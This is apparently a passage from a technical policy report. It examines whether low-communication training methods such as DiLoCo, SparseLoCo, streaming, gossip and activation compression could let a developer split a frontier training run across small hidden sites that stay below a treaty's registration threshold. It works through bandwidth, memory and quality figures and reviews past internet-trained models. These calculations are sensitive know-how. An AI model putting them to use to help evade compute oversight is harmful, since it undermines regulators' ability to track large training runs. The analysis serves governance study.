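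They also compared SparseLoCo with DeMo, a method from the start-up Nous Research that Peng and colleagues introduced in 2024. DeMo also combines top-k with error feedback, but its replicas exchange data after every step. Before choosing what to send, each replica applies a mathematical transform related to the one used in image compression. The next table gives the results for the 512-million-parameter model with 8 replicas. Each run used 10 billion training tokens, and DiLoCo and SparseLoCo used H = 15. The total is the size of one message multiplied by the number of exchanges.

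| Method | Share of values sent | Exchanges | One message | Total per replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 100% | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

At its better setting, SparseLoCo almost matched data parallelism while sending about 900 times less data. The DeMo figures call for some caution because they come from the developers of a competing method. SparseLoCo also slightly outperformed DiLoCo on a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 replicas and H = 50, reaching 2.36 compared with 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for data parallelism. On a small mixture-of-experts model, SparseLoCo came within 0.002 of data parallelism.

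These savings can't simply be multiplied together, because the longer the replicas train alone, the more parameters change by a meaningful amount and the more values the replicas have to send. In the 512-million-parameter tests with 8 replicas, quality was best when the replicas sent about 3 per cent of the values if they exchanged data every 15 steps (H = 15), and 25 per cent if they exchanged every 100. At these settings, the replicas at H = 100 sent slightly more values per training step than those at H = 15, and their loss was still worse, at 2.82. When they sent only 3 per cent at H = 100, the loss rose to 2.96. Combining very long intervals with very small messages is therefore likely to produce a worse model.

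The performance loss for a large model is uncertain. Covenant-72B sent 1.6 per cent of the values at H = 30, a harsher setting than the best ones in the small tests, and scored about as well as conventionally trained models of similar size. However, those models were trained on different data and in different amounts, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. A proper test would require training the same 72-billion-parameter model again in a datacentre, which Sarfi and colleagues consider too expensive to be practical.

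### Exchanging while computing

In ordinary DiLoCo, the chips sit idle during an exchange. Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids most of this waiting. It divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanges them at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, the replicas would exchange the first fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. The total data stays the same, but the connection carries it in smaller portions. For a 24-layer model split into three-layer fragments, peak demand falls by a factor of eight.

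The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit, so each has moved on by a few steps when the combined update arrives. To avoid losing that work, each replica mixes the update with its current parameters, for example by averaging the two. The shared information is slightly out of date by then, but this does little harm if the delay is short. In tests on a model with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 per cent. The researchers recommend no more than five steps, because longer delays save little extra time.

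The Streaming DiLoCo paper tested the full method, with fragments, overlap and 4-bit messages, on a one-billion-parameter model with two replicas and H = 100. After 250 billion tokens, Streaming DiLoCo and data parallelism both reached a loss of 2.45, but data parallelism had exchanged about 4,400 terabytes, 400 times as much as Streaming DiLoCo's 11. The paper estimates that over a 1 Gbit/s connection, the data-parallel run would have taken 1,097 hours and the streaming run 8.75, compared with 6.75 hours if communication were instantaneous.

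The method still needs a fast connection, although their title calls it a step "towards a distributed free lunch". In their simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, replicas needed between 1 and 5 Gbit/s to spend 95 per cent of their time computing. That is far less than the 100 to 300 Gbit/s that data parallelism needed, but even 1 Gbit/s is ten times the speed that Rahman assumes for a hidden site. Two replicas are also far fewer than a frontier-scale split run would need.

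Reducing the required bandwidth to 100 Mbit/s would probably also take SparseLoCo's stronger compression. Sarfi and colleagues tried that combination on a one-billion-parameter model, using 8 replicas and three fragments. Peak bandwidth demand fell to a third, and the loss stayed at 2.51. This is encouraging, but a frontier model would have to be split into far more fragments and trained over a much slower connection relative to its size.

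Streaming also reduces the extra chip memory that DiLoCo needs. Each replica has to store the last shared parameters and the outer momentum on top of what a conventional replica stores, which takes about two-thirds more memory. With streaming, the chips need this extra data for only one fragment at a time and can leave the rest in the server's ordinary memory. Douillard and colleagues estimate that this cuts the extra demand on the chips' memory to about 2 per cent for a model with 100 billion parameters.

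### A worked example at 100 Mbit/s

One of the configurations in Rahman's study shows how these methods might work together. Each site has 16 GH200s, Nvidia chips that are as fast as H100s but have more memory, and holds a replica of a model with 160 billion parameters. The sites have connections of 100 Mbit/s, compress their messages 150-fold and exchange them every 19 steps. Without compression, sending one replica's changes at 32 bits per parameter would take over 14 hours. With it, the time is

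160×10^9 × 32 ÷ 150 ÷ 10^8 ≈ 341 seconds

or a little under six minutes.

The computing time depends on how much text each replica processes per step. Covenant-72B used 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 393,000 tokens. With the same batch, and with the useful output of 1.27×10^16 FLOP per second that a 16-chip site achieves at 40 per cent utilisation, the 6ND formula gives

6 × 160×10^9 × 393,000 ÷ (1.27×10^16) ≈ 30 seconds

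for one step. Nineteen steps take about nine and a half minutes, so the replica could finish sending one set of changes well before the next was ready. If it stopped training while it sent them, it would be idle for over a third of the time. With streaming it could carry on. If the model were divided into 30 fragments, each would take about 11 seconds to send, less than the length of a single step.

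The size of the model makes no difference to this balance. Doubling the parameters doubles the message, but it also doubles the computation in each step. Rahman's figures fit this: on equally fast sites, a model with 91 billion parameters needs 18 steps between exchanges and one with 160 billion needs 19. The speed of the site does matter. A site with ten times as many chips would finish its 19 steps in under a minute and need ten times the bandwidth to keep up. A low registration threshold therefore has the awkward side effect of limiting how much bandwidth each site needs, because it keeps the sites slow.

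The example so far covers only sending, but each site also has to receive the other sites' changes, and the amount it receives can grow with the number of sites. In ordinary DiLoCo, the replicas can add their changes together as they pass them on, so each one receives only about as much as it sends. Sparse messages are harder to combine because each replica selects different parameters. In Covenant-72B, every participant downloaded every other participant's message separately. If seven sites did this in Rahman's example, each would download six messages, which would take 34 minutes at 100 Mbit/s. With 34 sites it would take just over three hours, and the replicas would have to train alone for about 380 steps to fill the time.

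Rahman's simulation uses 19 steps for both 7 and 34 sites, which implies that the exchange takes no longer as sites are added. That would be realistic if a central server combined the messages and compressed the result again before returning it. But the second compression would discard more information, and the published SparseLoCo tests do not include it. Without that second compression, the sites would need faster downloads. Home connections usually receive faster than they send, and Rahman gives American averages of 310 Mbit/s down and 57 Mbit/s up. At those speeds, seven sites could exchange everything in about 11 minutes, or 23 steps, but with 34 sites, downloading would still take an hour. The 100 Mbit/s figure is therefore reasonable for a few sites, but optimistic for dozens or hundreds unless they can combine their messages efficiently.

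The Covenant-72B run is the best practical check on these calculations, but its reported communication time doesn't match its reported connection speeds. Lidin and colleagues report that participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then needed only 70 seconds to exchange their changes, with connections limited to 110 Mbit/s up and 500 Mbit/s down. At the stated compression, each message was about 2 gigabytes, which would take about 145 seconds to upload, and downloading the messages of 19 other participants would take ten minutes. The reported time would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster. If so, the run is good evidence that the method works over fast commercial connections, but it doesn't show that household connections would be enough.

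### Exchanging with only some of the other sites

If exchanging data with every other site takes too long, a replica can exchange with only a few. Researchers call this gossip because information reaches the whole group by passing from one member to the next. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) combines gossip with top-k and error feedback. Each replica gets new partners each round, so changes spread quickly.

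DiLoCo's replicas all start each round with the same parameters, so a change such as "reduce this parameter by 0.1" gives the same result on every replica. Under gossip, the replicas are never quite identical. If a parameter is 1.0 on one replica and 1.2 on another, the same change leaves them at different values. SPICE replicas therefore send the new values of the selected parameters, adjusted for any changes they held back earlier. A receiver can average these with its own values without any record of the sender's earlier updates.

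SPICE works well with many replicas, although adding replicas usually reduces the quality of low-communication training. On a 134-million-parameter model, going from 8 to 128 replicas raised SPICE's loss only from 3.19 to 3.23, while data parallelism reached 3.17. The best gossip method without compression rose to 3.37. SPICE also did well on a 551-million-parameter model. On a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, its loss was 2.368, against 2.362 for data parallelism.

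Maintaining this quality takes more bandwidth as replicas are added. In the tests with many replicas, Cagnasso and colleagues had each replica exchange data with half of the others, sending each partner about 3 per cent of the model. Each replica therefore sent a total of one-eighth of the model per step to four partners when there were 8 replicas, and twice the model's size to 64 partners when there were 128, about as much as data parallelism sends. SPICE also exchanges data after every step, while DiLoCo and SparseLoCo run many steps between exchanges. SPICE's speed tests mostly used connections of 1 to 10 Gbit/s, and all eight chips were in one machine with artificially limited links.

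SPICE is more convincing as a way to cope with unreliable connections. In one test, the researchers slowed the links between two groups of replicas to 100 Mbit/s for five minutes. Data parallelism almost stopped, but SPICE kept about two-thirds of its normal speed, and 86 per cent when replicas did not have to wait for late messages. Rahman describes another 2026 method with a similar purpose, Decoupled DiLoCo, which updates the shared model as soon as enough replicas have sent their results and can use different types of chips in one run. Both methods would make a split run less fragile, but a developer with hundreds of sites on 100 Mbit/s connections would still need long intervals between exchanges and an efficient way to combine the results.

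## When the model does not fit at one site

In the calculations so far, every site held a complete replica of the model. This works only if the replica fits in the memory attached to the site's chips, and training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. Sixteen H100s, with 80 GB each, have 1,280 GB in total. A developer with more compute than the largest model that fits can use well could either train that model on far more text or divide a larger one between sites.

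### What fills the memory

Four kinds of data take up memory during training:

- **Weights.** These are the model's parameters, usually in a 16-bit format that takes 2 bytes each.
- **Gradients.** Developers often store these in 32 bits because they add up many small contributions over a batch.
- **Optimiser state.** AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It also needs a 32-bit master copy of the weights, since many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number.
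- **Activations.** The chips have to keep the intermediate values from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

Weights, gradients and optimiser state grow in proportion to the number of parameters. *Memory*, an online analysis of how DeepSeek-V3 fits on Nvidia chips, counts 2 bytes per parameter for weights, 4 for gradients and 8 for optimiser state, 14 in total. This is fairly low because DeepSeek stored the optimiser's running averages in 16 bits. Nvidia's *Distributed Optimizer*, a documentation page for its training software, gives 16 to 20 bytes, depending on the number formats. Chips at the same site can split this data over fast links, so whether it fits depends on the site's total memory.

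The memory needed for activations depends mainly on the model's shape and on how much text the chips process at once. Developers can save memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. Recomputing all of them takes a second forward pass, which increases the number of operations by a third.

### The largest model for one site

At 14 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB holds 91 billion parameters, the size Rahman assumes for a site with 16 H100s. But those parameters take up 1,274 GB, leaving only 6 GB for activations. Suppose the model has 80 layers with 8,192 activations per token, and the chips keep only the input to each layer. A sequence of 2,048 tokens then needs about 2.7 GB, so the site could process two sequences at a time, with almost no room for temporary data. At Nvidia's figures of 16 or 18 bytes per parameter, the site could hold at most 80 or 71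 billion parameters, even with no memory set aside for activations. An estimate of 70 to 80 billion is therefore safer than 91 billion.

Sites with other chips could hold more parameters. In Rahman's model, a site with 16 GH200s holds 160 billion and one with 50 A100s holds 250 billion, though both sites exceed the memory limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

A site can also keep some of the data in its servers' ordinary memory, which the 1,280 GB limit doesn't count, but moving the data back and forth takes time. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers et al., 2023) tested this on Nvidia's older V100 chips. With layers as wide as those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a batch took 273 minutes this way, compared with 168 minutes with the layers divided between machines connected at 500 Mbit/s. The limit therefore makes larger models slower to train at one site, but doesn't rule them out.

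### A small model and more text

For a fixed amount of compute, a developer can choose between a larger model and more text, since C = 6ND. Rahman judges this choice by the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. It predicts the loss as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where E is the error that no model could avoid, and A, B, a and b are constants fitted to experiments. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows. The lowest loss for a given amount of compute comes from increasing both together, and a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N gives C = 120N².

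The compute-optimal model for 10^24 FLOP has about 91 billion parameters, the size that Rahman assigns to one site. Memory is therefore hardly an obstacle to a run just over the limit in MIRI's draft. The compute-optimal size rises to about 290 billion parameters for 10^25 FLOP and about 910 billion for 10^26.

A developer can still spend 10^26 FLOP on a small model by overtraining it, which means using more text than the compute-optimal amount. The returns diminish because A/N^a, the part of the loss that depends on model size, stays fixed. More text reduces only the part that depends on the amount of training text, and each doubling reduces it by less than the one before.

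The table shows the effect in some of Rahman's configurations. Local-equivalent compute is the FLOP one central cluster would need to match the training progress of the split run. Quality-adjusted compute is even lower when the model is too small for the amount of text it is trained on.

| Local-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Text, relative to optimal | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) | Share left |
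|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3×10^24 | 91 billion | 1.3 times | 1.3×10^24 | 98% |
| 1.0×10^25 | 160 billion | 7 times | 6.4×10^24 | 63% |
| 2.1×10^25 | 160 billion | 21 times | 7.8×10^24 | 37% |
| 1.0×10^26 | 180 billion, over two sites | 51 times | 2.1×10^25 | 21% |

With the 160-billion-parameter model, doubling the local-equivalent compute from 10^25 FLOP adds only about a fifth to the quality-adjusted figure.

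The developer may also run out of text. Rahman assumes that the developer has enough good text to avoid repeating any, and estimates that the largest runs need tens of trillions of tokens, more than developers have assembled from the open web. The last row of the table seems to need even more. At 20 tokens per parameter, the optimal amount for 180 billion parameters is 3.6 trillion tokens, and 51 times that is over 180 trillion, about 12 times what DeepSeek-V3 used. A model learns less from repeated text, so the result would be worse than the table suggests.

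Moderate overtraining is normal, however. Running a model over its lifetime usually takes within a factor of ten of the compute used to train it, and a smaller model takes less compute to run. Many developers therefore choose a smaller model than the scaling law recommends, and Rahman accepts that quality-adjusted compute penalises modest overtraining too heavily. This is a reasonable argument for training on a few times the optimal amount of text, but a weak argument for training on 51 times that amount.

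### Dividing the layers between sites

The alternative is to use pipeline parallelism between sites, so that a group of them holds one replica. The activations and gradients at each boundary must then cross the internet. DiLoCo's long intervals between synchronizations don't help, because the second site can't start on a batch until it has the first site's output.

The machines must send each other a lot of data. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, each on a different machine. A sequence of about 4,000 tokens produces 67 MB of activations at every boundary between machines. Sending them across one boundary takes about 5 seconds at 100 Mbit/s, so a forward pass through the whole model takes around three minutes.

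A split run would have fewer boundaries but much faster machines. Take Rahman's 180-billion-parameter model, divided equally between two sites with 16 H100s each, and assume that it is as wide as GPT-3, with 12,288 activations per token. At 16 bits each, every token sends about 197,000 bits in each direction. A site with a useful output of 1.27×10^16 FLOP per second, holding 90 billion parameters, can process

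1.27×10^16 ÷ (6 × 90×10^9) ≈ 23,500 tokens per second

The connection would therefore have to carry about 4.6 Gbit/s each way. At 100 Mbit/s, the chips would be busy about 2 per cent of the time.

Ryabinin and colleagues found that slow connections hold back wider models less, because wider models do more computation for each bit they send. They call this the square-cube law. Doubling a layer's width doubles the activations it passes on but quadruples its parameters and hence most of its computation. In tests with one layer on each V100 and connections of 500 Mbit/s, the chips were busy 18 per cent of the time with a small model, 32 per cent with a width of 4,096 and 82 per cent with GPT-3's width.

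Latency matters more here than in exchanges between replicas. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds, the 82 per cent fell to 60 per cent. Developers can hide some of the delay by keeping several batches in progress at once, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) did in *Agora* when they trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model Pluralis-8B across volunteers' computers.

Avraham and colleagues calculate that doubling a model's width halves the bandwidth needed per unit of computation. But this assumes that each machine still holds the same number of layers, and so four times as many parameters. A site that is already full can't hold more parameters, so with wider layers it does the same amount of computation per token but has to send more activations. Widening the model therefore raises the bandwidth needed per unit of computation, reversing the usual benefit of the square-cube law. A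 compute-optimal model for 10^26 FLOP would fill ten sites at 14 bytes per parameter. If its width grew with the cube root of its size, as it does when models get deeper and wider in proportion, each boundary between sites would have to carry about 8 Gbit/s each way.

### Compressing the activations

The methods that shrink exchanges between replicas work poorly on activations. A replica can hold back a small change and send it later, but the next site needs the current batch's activations immediately. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) adds that activations contain less redundancy than gradients, and that errors accumulate through later layers.

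Ramasinghe and colleagues at the start-up Pluralis Research solve this by changing the model so that its activations can be described with fewer numbers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for each token. The researchers restrict the layers so that all these results lie in the same small set of directions, called a subspace. Similarly, two coordinates are enough to locate a coin on a known tabletop, although the room has three dimensions. If a list of 4,096 numbers can vary in only 41 directions, a site can send 41 numbers and the next site can reconstruct all 4,096.

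The initial values for each token don't fit in the subspace, so every site stores a fixed table of them. The sender subtracts these values before compressing, and the receiver looks them up and adds them back. The sites compress gradients into the same subspace when sending them back.

Ramasinghe and colleagues call the method lossless because the receiver recovers the activations exactly, but the restriction could still limit what the model learns. They argue that it does little harm because the matrices it applies to drift towards a small subspace even in ordinary training, as they observed in a 2-billion-parameter model. They report compression of up to 100 times with no loss of performance. They also report that an 8-billion-parameter model with its layers split across four regions learned as well as one trained over datacentre links.

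At that rate, the pair of sites in the earlier example would need only 46 Mbit/s for activations, although the same connection would also have to carry exchanges with other replicas. Rahman's results are much less favourable. The cheapest configuration for 10^26 FLOP uses 4,706 sites in pairs. Running continuously for 740 days, these sites could perform about 3.8×10^27 FLOP, but the reported efficiency implies that only about 2.5×10^26 FLOP went into training. The chips would be busy about 7 per cent of the time, presumably because they would spend the rest waiting for activations. If subspace compression worked as well at this scale as Pluralis reports, a developer would need far fewer sites.

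### Tests in combination with SparseLoCo

A run split this way would need compression both between replicas and within them. Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested this combination on small models in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*. They divided each replica into stages, compressed the activations eightfold and exchanged changes between replicas with SparseLoCo every 50 steps.

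| Parameters | Loss with SparseLoCo alone | Loss with compressed activations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178 million | 3.07 | 3.14 | 2% |
| 512 million | 2.73 | 2.84 | 4% |
| 1 billion | 2.75 | 2.91 | 6% |

Obeidi and colleagues describe the result at 1 billion parameters as consistent with those for the smaller models, but the penalty was larger. Three results don't establish a trend, especially since the largest model had two replicas instead of eight and used smaller batches. Still, the results show no sign that the penalty shrinks as models grow.

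Better tuning lowered the 512-million-parameter model's loss from 2.84 to 2.82, and training the untuned version on 20 per cent more text lowered it to 2.78. Stronger compression raised the loss, which reached 2.96 at 96 times, close to the rate that Pluralis reports as harmless. Eightfold compression also raised the loss in ordinary training, from 2.75 to 2.81, so SparseLoCo is not the only cause. The two groups used somewhat different versions of the method, and neither has tested it on a model near 180 billion parameters.

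Mixing compressed and uncompressed replicas worked better. With activations left uncompressed in half the replicas, the loss was 2.82 without extra tuning, and training on 20 per cent more text brought it down to 2.75. This is useful for a volunteer network that includes a few large clusters, but it wouldn't help a developer whose model is too big for any single site, because every replica would have to send activations over slow connections.

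Obeidi and colleagues also simulated a 70-billion-parameter model split into four stages and found that chips could stay busy over 97 per cent of the time on links of 100 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s. They presumably assumed participants much slower than a 16-chip site, because at a model width of 8,192 such a site would produce about 2 Gbit/s at each boundary between stages, even after eightfold compression.

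Each extra boundary can also add to the quality loss. In Rahman's cautious scenario, dividing a replica among eight sites leaves 56 per cent of the training progress, equivalent to losing about 8 per cent at each of the seven boundaries.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model makes the memory problem worse. Each token uses only a few of its experts, but the chips have to store all of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its training compute implies that each token uses about 37 billion. At 14 bytes per parameter, the full model needs about 9,400 GB of memory, or at least eight sites with 16 H100s each. A dense model, in which every token uses every parameter, could do the same computation per token in about 520 GB, which fits at one site. Rahman's seven-site configuration matches DeepSeek-V3's training compute, but with a dense model of 160 billion parameters.

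Pipeline training is also harder, because each site does little computation for every token it passes on. DeepSeek-V3 has 7,168 activations per token and, if split among eight sites, would need about 52 Gbit/s each way at every boundary, or over 500 Mbit/s after hundredfold compression. Exchanges between replicas are also slower relative to computation, because message size grows with all 671 billion parameters, while computation grows only with the 37 billion used for each token. To keep the same ratio of computation to communication, replicas would have to train for about 18 times as many steps between exchanges as those of a dense model.

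Another option is to put different experts at different sites. According to *Memory*, DeepSeek-V3's experts hold over 40 times as many weights as the rest of its layers, so this would solve most of the storage problem. But tokens would have to be sent to their experts and back in nearly every layer. Even on a datacentre network, DeepSeek limited how many machines each token could be sent to. Epoch AI points to two research projects, Learning@home and SPES, that place experts on separate computers, but neither is evidence that the approach works at frontier scale.

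Small sites therefore give a developer a reason to use dense models. Developers favour mixture-of-experts models because these models usually perform better for the same training compute, so a developer who had to use a dense model would lose that advantage too. Quality-adjusted compute does not include this loss, because its scaling law compares dense models only with one another.

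## What has been trained across scattered sites so far

The four main models that developers have trained over the internet are all dense, and their training compute ranges from about 3×10^22 to 4.8×10^23 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would have required inspectors to approve every one of these runs, and the largest used nearly half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the treaty's ban on training begins. The four runs show that low-communication training works outside the laboratory, but the largest used only about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

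### Whole replicas over the internet

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on servers that companies and individuals contributed. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) lists 26 contributors, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and people known only by online nicknames. Prime Intellect decided who could take part. At the peak, 14 participants trained at once with eight H100s each. Each participant trained its own copy of the model for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then exchanged its changes with the others at 8 bits per number. Epoch AI puts the exchange at 7 minutes. Lidin and colleagues give an average of 8.3 minutes at the peak, so the chips spent 82 per cent of the time computing.

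INTELLECT-1's hardware makes it the closest public example of a split run, because each of its nodes had eight H100s, half of what MIRI's draft allows at an unregistered site.

Covenant-72B, which the start-up Covenant AI released in March 2026, used eight times as much compute. It has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives 4.8×10^23 FLOP. Anyone with suitable hardware could join through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. A program scored each participant's update by how much it reduced the model's error on sample text, and rejected updates that appeared to come from careless or dishonest participants. Each round used at most 20 updates, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run.

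Participants spent 94.5 per cent of the time in the training phase, with 70 seconds of exchange after every 20 minutes of training. During that phase, a participant with the minimum hardware used only about 24 per cent of its chips' top speed. Each participant processed 30 batches of 393,000 tokens in 20 minutes, which works out at about 4.2×10^15 FLOP per second. The minimum hardware was eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, with a combined top speed of about 1.8×10^16 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The gap may be partly because the 20-minute period was fixed, so a fast participant could finish early and wait.

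The Covenant-72B run is good evidence for the training method, but its sites were a little too large to count as sub-threshold. Each participant's eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, slightly more than the limit in MIRI's draft, so each would have had to register even if it had trained alone.

The run also needed supervision. Fewer participants joined than the developers had planned for, so they had to reduce the training step size over a longer schedule. Late in the run, the loss stopped improving until they scaled down the combined updates. At the average level of participation, training on 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 80 days, so a two-year split run would give such problems far more time to appear.

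Nous Research's Consilience 40B is between these two models in size. Lidin and colleagues list it at 40 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 2.9×10^23 FLOP. Participants needed approval to join and used the company's own DeMo method.

### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues gave these three models and several centrally trained ones the same seven tests. The MMLU test consists of four-option questions on academic subjects, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. The last column of the table shows each model's average across all seven tests.

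| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6.0×10^22 | 32.7 | 57.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Central | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4×10^22 | 41.7 | 61.3 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | 24.2 | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | 67.1 | 69.6 |
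| LLM360 K2 | Central | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5×10^23 | 65.5 | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Central | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4×10^23 | 65.6 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B matched K2 with slightly less compute and came within two points of LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half of that model's compute. A large loss of quality from training across scattered sites is therefore unlikely. But Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and developers have since become better at selecting training text. Covenant AI also finished the run with 14 billion tokens of instructions, code, mathematics and other selected text, which improved the results on harder tasks. A centralized run on the same data might have beaten all three models.

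INTELLECT-1 scored below LLaMA-2-7B on every test, although it was more than a year newer. Some of the difference is because LLaMA-2-7B was trained with 40 per cent more compute. On Epoch AI's index of model ability, INTELLECT-1 would rank about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model of similar age and training compute. Epoch AI therefore considers the loss of ability from scattered training modest.

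Consilience did much worse. It scored no better than guessing on MMLU, and LLaMA-2-7B beat it on every test with less than a third of the compute, a reminder that a FLOP total doesn't measure ability. The training method may not be to blame. Consilience's data included source code and text in many languages, which help little on English tests, and Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from its first run while the project was still under way.

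The company 0G Labs (2026) disputes that Covenant-72B is the largest model of this kind. In a press release, it claimed to have trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile and connections of 1 Gbit/s. Training compute depends equally on model size and the amount of text, so a model of that size would have to process about 740 billion tokens to match Covenant-72B's compute. 0G Labs has started retraining the model and promises to publish its weights, checkpoints and test results. For now, Covenant-72B is the largest run with a well-documented compute total.

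### A model divided among many small machines

In a harder attempt, Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B on machines that each held only part of the model, finishing in June 2026. More than three-quarters of the contributors' machines had consumer or workstation graphics cards, and the rest had the L40S, a comparable datacentre card. Avraham and colleagues divided the model's 8.6 billion parameters into seven pipeline stages, each with copies on several machines. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, about 60 at a time, and the run processed 500 billion tokens. The developers measured its compute at 3.1×10^22 FLOP.

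The machines had a combined top speed equal to only about 40 H100s. Pluralis ran the first and last stages entirely on its own datacentre machines, which provided 30 per cent of the total capacity. It also kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. If these were as fast as its others, Pluralis provided more than half of the computing power. The run is therefore weaker evidence of how much compute volunteers can supply than the figure of 330 contributors suggests.

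For the same chip capacity, the network processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a central H100 cluster training a similar model. Overall utilisation was 24 per cent. In the middle stages, a typical batch took 276 milliseconds to compute and 139 milliseconds to send. These speeds depended on compressing the activations a hundredfold and on fairly good connections. The contributors' median download speed was 703 Mbit/s, seven times what Rahman assumes for a hidden site.

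Machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times. Around step 40,000, a large group left at once and the loss rose, but it recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. A single organisation would probably have steadier machines, so its run would be less vulnerable to such disruption.

The evidence on quality is harder to interpret. Avraham and colleagues found that a run on a reliable central cluster reached a slightly lower loss than Pluralis-8B, but it covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps and used the same compressed activations. The comparison therefore measures the harm from unreliable machines and connections, but does not show whether hundredfold compression itself makes a model worse, as it did in small tests by Obeidi and colleagues. Pluralis also set its learning schedule for 154,900 steps but stopped at 60,000, so the final model is probably weaker than one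 trained with a schedule designed for 500 billion tokens.

### Large companies with several datacentres

Large companies have trained much bigger models at more than one site. According to *multicluster training*, an online reference page, Google trained Gemini "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". It used groups of 4,096 TPUv4s, Google's own AI processors. At 275 TFLOP/s per chip, each group has the computing power of over 1,100 H100s, about 70 times the limit in MIRI's draft. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Kryś and colleagues cite as an example, was also trained across multiple sites.

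NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in one datacentre, then on about the same number split between two datacentres roughly 1,000 kilometres apart. NVIDIA reports that the two-site run kept over 96 per cent of the single-site speed.

Distance was therefore not much of an obstacle, but low bandwidth would have been. At 32 bits per parameter, the gradient for this model is almost 11 trillion bits. Sending it once takes 30 hours at 100 Mbit/s and less than two minutes at 100 Gbit/s. Prime Intellect says connections between scattered groups of chips range from 200 Mbit/s to 100 Gbit/s. A company with its own fibre can match or exceed the top of that range and keep using ordinary data parallelism, which doesn't affect the model's quality. Its datacentres are also large enough to hold complete replicas of the model, and it has only a few of them to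 coordinate.

These advantages also make such runs easy for a regulator to find. Epoch AI points out that compute is easy to track when it is in a few huge datacentres, or in smaller but still large ones joined by dedicated fibre. The two halves of the Nemotron run had about 1,500 chips each, so both would have needed registration under the draft treaty.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo method comes closer to the conditions of a split run. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have been on the same connections. Douillard describes this bandwidth as relatively achievable with existing internet connections between datacentres, but it is still 20 to 50 times the 100 Mbit/s in Rahman's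 model.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which groups of chips don't have to wait for one another and a central program collects their updates one fragment of the model at a time. Its experiments divided the model into 24 fragments and exchanged one at each step.

Google's experiments also provide the best controlled evidence on quality at this scale. Google compared Decoupled DiLoCo with data parallelism by training a 5-billion-parameter model with each method on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3×10^22 FLOP. With eight groups of chips, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 69.8 per cent on text tests and 58.8 per cent on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 per cent for data parallelism. Results were also close for a 9-billion-parameter model and for mixture-of-experts models. The method seems to cause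 almost no loss of quality with eight well-connected groups, but the tests did not include hundreds of groups or the extreme compression that slow connections require.

Hardware failures matter more as a run grows. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds on average. Data parallelism that could continue on fewer chips spent 58 per cent of its capacity on useful work, compared with 88 per cent for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups. At the same failure rate, a split run with 10,000 chips would lose a chip about every 53 minutes. If all the sites had to wait for one another, each failure could stop the whole run.

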